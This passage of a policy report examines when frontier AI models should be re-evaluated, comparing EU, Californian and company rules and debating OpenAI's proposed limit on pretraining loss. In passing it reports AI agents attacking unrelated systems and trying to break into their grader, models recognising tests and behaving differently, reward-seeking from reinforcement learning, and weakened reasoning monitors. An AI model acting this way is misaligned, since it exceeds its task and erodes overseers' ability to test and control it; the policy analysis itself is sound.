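Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if nothing relevant has changed or if they will release a more capable model within a month. According to the reference page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a model can also be exempt from outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The comparison depends partly on benchmark results, and the developer must have no known reason to expect that differences between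 the models, including in their architecture, will increase the risk.

### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release each new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to the National Law Review. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not define "substantially modified" or set a ratio like the Commission's. Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety plans how they decide that a change is substantial enough to require a new report.

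A developer that gave a frontier model reasoning training on the scale of R1's would publish a new report if it judged changes by their effect on capability, but might not if it judged them by added compute. California's approach can cover gains from any source, but two developers could treat the same change differently. Outsiders can still compare developers' criteria, and a large developer has to follow its own plan.

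### When companies test again

Leading AI companies had rules for repeating safety tests before California's law required published plans. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way, meaning a fourfold rise in effective compute in the areas of concern or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The first versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also used multiples of effective compute as triggers. Later versions of all three put more weight on judgements about capability.

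| Company | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024: fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | February 2026: a risk report every three to six months, with added analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | December 2023: more than a twofold rise in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025: any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a risk level its existing safeguards report does not cover |
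| Google DeepMind | May 2024: sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | September 2025: first release of a new frontier model, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance |

Anthropic's fourfold rule would probably have required a new assessment after reasoning training, given Ho and Berg's central estimate of a tenfold gain. A new architecture could also trigger it. A mixture of experts with a sevenfold gain would have passed the limit with no increase in actual compute, though a twofold gain alone would not have been enough.

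Effective compute is difficult to measure. Ho and Berg's estimates ranged from 1 to 100, so a company could have placed the same model above or below a fourfold limit. The six-month rule did not depend on such an estimate.

The later rules avoid converting capability into compute, but a company still needs test results to decide whether a gain is "significant" or "meaningful". In practice, it has to run quick tests on most updates to decide which ones need a full assessment, much as the EU code describes. If the quick tests miss a new ability, the company may never run the full assessment.

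### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. Manufacturers of AI devices may want to retrain them often, which could require repeated applications. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve planned changes in advance.

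A manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays could allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the program still finds at least 90% of cases in a fixed set of test images. If an update meets the agreed conditions, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Using the program to detect lung cancer would be a new intended use and need a separate review.

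Under such a plan, a manufacturer could use a lot of compute for an update without triggering a new review, but a small update that failed its test would fall outside the plan. The 2022 law also limits gradual drift. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing a device with an earlier one, it must compare against the version of the earlier device that the FDA reviewed, without changes made later under the plan.

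The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, products for sensitive uses such as recruitment. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the developer planned it and covered it in the initial assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that an outside company can become the new provider if its modification makes a system high-risk. A company can do this without training the model, for example by adapting a general chatbot to screen job applicants.

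CERRE notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems is harder to determine. This makes the FDA's approach difficult to copy, because nobody can list in advance every use an update might affect. But a developer could agree to a narrower plan that specifies the tasks and maximum compute for a stage of reinforcement learning, schedules tests for biological and cyber risks at set points, and requires a new review if any score passes an agreed limit. The tests would have to cover more than the skills the developer meant to improve, since R1-Zero became worse at following instructions as it learned to reason.

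### Architecture as a trigger

No current EU or Californian rule requires a review merely because a developer changes a model's architecture. OpenAI's 2023 framework came closest, since a new architecture could have counted as a "major algorithmic breakthrough".

The EU mostly requires documentation. According to the European Commission, developers of general-purpose models must describe the architecture in their technical documentation, unless they qualify for the open-source exemption. Samwald and colleagues write that signatories should also keep a detailed description of the architecture for at least ten years after release. Signatories must also report information that helps the EU's AI Office understand material changes in risk, such as a summary of any new architecture that materially improves capability or computational efficiency.

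Triggering a review at every architecture change would cause many unnecessary reviews, because most transformer modifications bring little or no gain. It would also have missed R1.

A new architecture can affect safety even if it does not make a model more capable. Another example in the EU code is a model whose written reasoning becomes harder for people to read, which could weaken safeguards that rely on monitoring that reasoning. Safeguards that use the network's internal activity may also stop working after a redesign. A narrower trigger could require developers to retest safeguards whenever they change a part of the network the safeguards depend on.

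### Distillation and small updates

Rules based on weights can miss abilities that a model acquires from another model's outputs. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from R1. The new model's weights came from Qwen, not R1. If the 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass over them used 8 billion tokens, about 0.04% of the 18 trillion in Qwen2.5's pretraining. Even many passes would have fallen far short of the one-third test.

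Rules that compare capabilities can cover this case only if they apply to the smaller model. The EU code would apply to it only if it posed systemic risk. A lineage record based only on weights would also be misleading, because it would list Qwen as the parent and omit the source of most of the new reasoning ability.

Small updates pose a different problem because they accumulate. Eight efficiency gains of 1.2-fold, the size Dario Amodei considers typical, multiply to a 4.3-fold gain, enough to pass a fourfold limit measured from the last fully assessed model. A company that compared each version only with the one before would find a 1.2-fold gain every time and never reach the limit. The comparison therefore needs a fixed starting point, as in the FDA's system and Anthropic's 2024 policy.

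The guidelines do not explain whether outside developers should add successive modifications together when applying the one-third test. Suppose one company adds 30% to a model's training compute, and a second company adds 30% to the new total. The final model has had 69% more training compute than the original, but neither company added more than a third of the compute used to train the model it started with. For the original developer, all training counts towards the systemic-risk threshold, so small additions eventually matter.

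### The case for lineage records

A lineage record can help regulators and developers decide which earlier tests still apply. Under the EU code, a developer need not repeat parts of an assessment that are still appropriate. To identify those parts, it has to know which version was assessed and what has changed since.

Some findings about a model remain useful for its descendants. If researchers found that someone had planted harmful material in the pretraining text of Olmo 3 Base, they would know to check both Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct. A test of what a base model knows about dangerous pathogens would also be a useful starting point for assessing its descendants, although later training might make that knowledge easier to use. Findings about behaviour are less likely to carry over, as the changes in Thomson's safety scores suggest.

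Besides the parent's weights, a useful record would list any models whose outputs the developer used for training, changes to the architecture, the compute added at each stage and the last version to receive a full assessment. Regulators could then add up small changes and notice when a model differed greatly from the version that was tested. Researchers such as Ho and Berg would also no longer have to guess which earlier model a new one was built from.

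But a record cannot replace tests of capability. The entry for R1 would list the same architecture as V3 and a modest amount of extra compute, but would give little indication of how much the model had improved at mathematics. Developers also cannot record every source of a model's abilities, such as the AI-written answers on some web pages in V3's pretraining text.

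## The proposed limit on pretraining loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026, he also proposed that AI companies agree on a level of pretraining loss and not go below it until they could monitor their models better. This limit would not depend on compute or lineage, and it would cover most improvements in pretraining, whatever their source. Much of the criticism concerns the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

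### How the limit would work

Pachocki expects surprising new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which ones. He also expects models to recognise more often when they are being tested or trained. The main current methods of checking a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) would then become less reliable.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of the proposal. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to look for flaws in the arguments that they are safe, by the time anyone first uses them. He also proposes a series of "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor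 to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

The passage gives no number for the first limit, and OpenAI employees told critics that it was not yet a specific proposal. There may be little time to settle the details. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. If loss falls by about 0.156 a year, METR's estimate for 2026, the company would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four.

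### Advantages over a compute threshold

If a developer adopts a mixture of experts that makes training seven times as efficient and uses the same compute as before, it gets no closer to a compute threshold, but its model's loss falls closer to a loss limit. The same would have happened when the transformer replaced the LSTM, or when developers adopted the Chinchilla balance between model size and data. Regulators would not have to decide whether a change counted as architecture or training, or even know what the change was, which matters because the leading companies no longer publish their designs.

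Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to be gains in compute efficiency. For example, Anthropic's pretraining loss fell in 2026 even though most of its new models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

As with compute, a developer can estimate before a large training run whether it will cross the limit. Loss falls along smooth curves, so the developer can extrapolate from smaller runs. Kaplan, who has doubts about the proposal, agrees that loss is an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

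The measure would still miss part of the gain from better data. If a developer selected its training text more strictly, as Nait Saada and colleagues did in their experiments, the resulting model could be more capable but have a higher loss, which would put it further from the limit.

### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself names. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it is far from the tests people could act on, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

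Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokeniser splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they are. Dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens would remove this effect, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment is not hard. The companies also test on different text, which makes their losses harder to compare, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on the text would predict it unusually well.

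A loss of 0.70 also doesn't directly show whether a model can find software flaws or help someone design a pathogen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Any limit is therefore partly arbitrary. This doesn't trouble Larsen and colleagues much, because they think companies already have good reasons to slow down, including weak security and poor methods of control, so the limit does not have to sit just above a known danger.

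It is hard to tell how strict a limit is because the floor is unknown. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−0.1), where C is effective compute. Lowering the loss from 0.732 to 0.70 then takes 4.4 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.50, and about 140 times as much if the floor is 0.65. A limit at 0.70 could therefore take effect within months if the floor is 0.50, but might make no difference for years if it is 0.65.

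### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. His main concern is recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors) without human oversight. He sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The proposed limit on pretraining loss does not cover gains from reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had adopted a limit of 0.90 in 2024, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable of the two. The limit also would not have stopped DeepSeek from turning V3 into R1.

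Companies could also manipulate the loss. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan argues that choices about training setup and test format can shift it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but considers loss harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures.

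Larsen and colleagues suggest that skilled outside auditors could read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. They expect that auditors would notice blatant cheating, but they are less sure that anyone could define it. A company might switch to an objective other than predicting the next token, adopt a new tokeniser, or select its data more strictly for reasons unrelated to the limit.

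Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Efficiency gains in pretraining would push them further in that direction. A company at the limit could use a better architecture to build a smaller model with the same loss. The smaller model would need less compute to generate answers, which would leave more for reinforcement learning.

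The alignment concern is that reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can sometimes get the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in this training make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake. A company that made up for a loss limit with broader reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen reward-seeking in its models.

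This supports Kaplan's objection but does not settle it, because none of this work compares two equally capable models, one with a better base and one with more reinforcement learning. Better base models have risks too. Pachocki expects alignment checks to get worse as loss falls.

### How much a limit would slow progress

In Ivanov's study, open-weight models at a fixed loss improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models did overall. If the result also holds for the leading closed models, a loss limit could slow progress by at most about half, from 13 index points a year to about 7.

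Progress would slow by less than half if companies responded to the limit by putting more effort into post-training. But post-training might run out of easy gains if the base model never improved. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did little for its weakest base models, though those were far weaker than any model the limit would affect.

Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn current base models into an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. Such a system could probably build even more capable ones despite the limit. They conclude that a lasting slowdown would need other restrictions too. Ivanov argues that halving the pace would be better than doing nothing, and might be the right amount of slowing.

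### Improvements that companies could store up

A loss limit restricts the models a company trains but not its research into better methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that those methods would pile up unused. If the limit were then loosened, or a company broke it, that company could apply them all at once and return close to the original trend. A leak or theft could also give them to a developer outside the agreement.

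Ivanov roughly estimates that after a year under the limit, models would be about 6 index points below where they would otherwise have been, or half a year of normal progress. If research on pretraining had continued at full speed, a company could make up much of that difference with its next large training run. Those gains would then come in one jump instead of gradually, and safety teams would have less time to adapt.

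The unused improvements could be larger than that if research speeds up. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. Anthropic shares the worry that companies would spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, even in its simplest form, a pause of a few months on training models with lower loss. They argue that stored improvements do more harm than good only if the later burst outweighs the time gained, and that a burst need not happen if governments or companies raise the limit gradually or keep it in place. Other ways of slowing down have similar effects. For example, companies that moved compute from research to other uses could later move it back. Pachocki's version would also store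 up fewer improvements than a limit on overall capability, because companies could keep using their improvements in post-training. Kaplan objects to this gap, but closing it would store up more improvements.

Stein-Perlman would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. That restriction would be hard to define. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data contributed more than all the changes to the model recipe, so a rule that covered algorithms but not data could miss the larger source of gains. Inspectors would also need to see small experiments, since a useful method may first appear in a run far too small to attract attention. Stein-Perlman would rather limit the compute available for AI research, or delay the use of new models, than restrict which models a company may create.

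### Triggers based on tested capability

Kaplan would combine several measures, which according to oaoage are a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data on these measures with OpenAI and other companies.

A limit on tested capability would have caught o3 and, if set at the right level, R1. It would count gains from architecture, data and reinforcement learning, as long as the tests covered the abilities that had improved. It would also account for inference compute, because testers choose how long the model may reason.

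However, the result depends on those choices and on the benchmarks, and the tests need at least a partly trained model. If models get better at recognising tests, as Pachocki expects, some may also behave differently during them. Loss on ordinary text is probably less affected, because nothing in the text makes it obvious to a base model that a safety decision depends on its predictions.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for building smarter AI while limiting superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need adequate safeguards before each step up, and that the suggested measure is Pachocki's. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing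 Too Fast* that Altman added that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety grow.

Pretraining loss is a poor measure for this aim. No loss value marks the point where a model equals a person, and a model can be far better than people at mathematics but worse at other work. Developers would also have to decide which people to compare models with. If those people use AI tools, each new model raises the standard for the next one.

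### Triggers based on research speed-up

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down mainly because AI has begun to build its own successors. Amodei thinks this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He also cites an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He thinks more capable agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage, and that an extra year or two for work on alignment could greatly reduce that risk.

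A trigger based on research speed-up could give an earlier warning than a test of the finished model, because it applies to the process that produces new models. It would also cover discoveries that a company had made but not yet used, which a loss limit would not. But it would miss sudden gains from human discoveries, such as the transformer and the training method behind R1.

Measuring the speed-up is difficult even from inside a company. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about how to combine the evidence. Anthropic said it had redacted information that could help other developers move faster. To check such a trigger, outsiders would often need the information that companies most want to protect.

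Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that companies could publish: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The share of research that AI performs is easier to measure than how much AI speeds up research, but the two can differ greatly. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for chips to run experiments and AI does everything else instantly, the project finishes only twice as fast. One company's figures may also be a poor guide to another's, since Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

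Anthropic would address the problem of trust by letting evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company. They would have similar access to its internal risk teams, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor these figures. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place among a bank's staff. Such evaluators could also check a loss measurement, since Pachocki's post doesn't specify who would judge it.

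### What companies have agreed

No company has committed to a loss limit. The main agreement with the US government is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed it and that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says its terms leave the companies to police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

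Altman has linked the accord to Pachocki's idea. The signatories agreed to develop standards and best practices for safety, and Altman thinks a discussion of perplexity could contribute to them. A loss limit could therefore result from the accord, but it is not one of its terms.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| White House accord on controls, audits and board oversight | Signed by six companies, voluntary |
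| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Voluntary commitment, work has begun |
| Waiting period before Anthropic uses a new model to improve later ones | Company policy, 14 days |
| Common limits on pretraining loss | Proposed by OpenAI |
| Limits on AI capability compared with people | Proposed by OpenAI |
| Law with a speed limit on self-improvement | Outlined by Amodei |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes the law and sets out five principles. Besides the speed limit, the law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would include broader measures to pace development. Landymore reports that Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment.

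The 14-day wait applies to a new frontier model whether its gains came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a new design. But the wait is no longer for a very large improvement than for a small one. Apollo Research has also announced a pilot with OpenAI that is meant to lead towards embedded evaluations.

Competing companies may not be free to agree on limits by themselves. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that companies could adopt individually, but a company that did so alone would risk falling behind its rivals. Governments do not yet have a settled plan to enforce either kind of limit. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "pacing" has become popular before anyone has worked out what it would mean in practice. Without a workable version, he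 warns, policymakers may adopt a flawed one.
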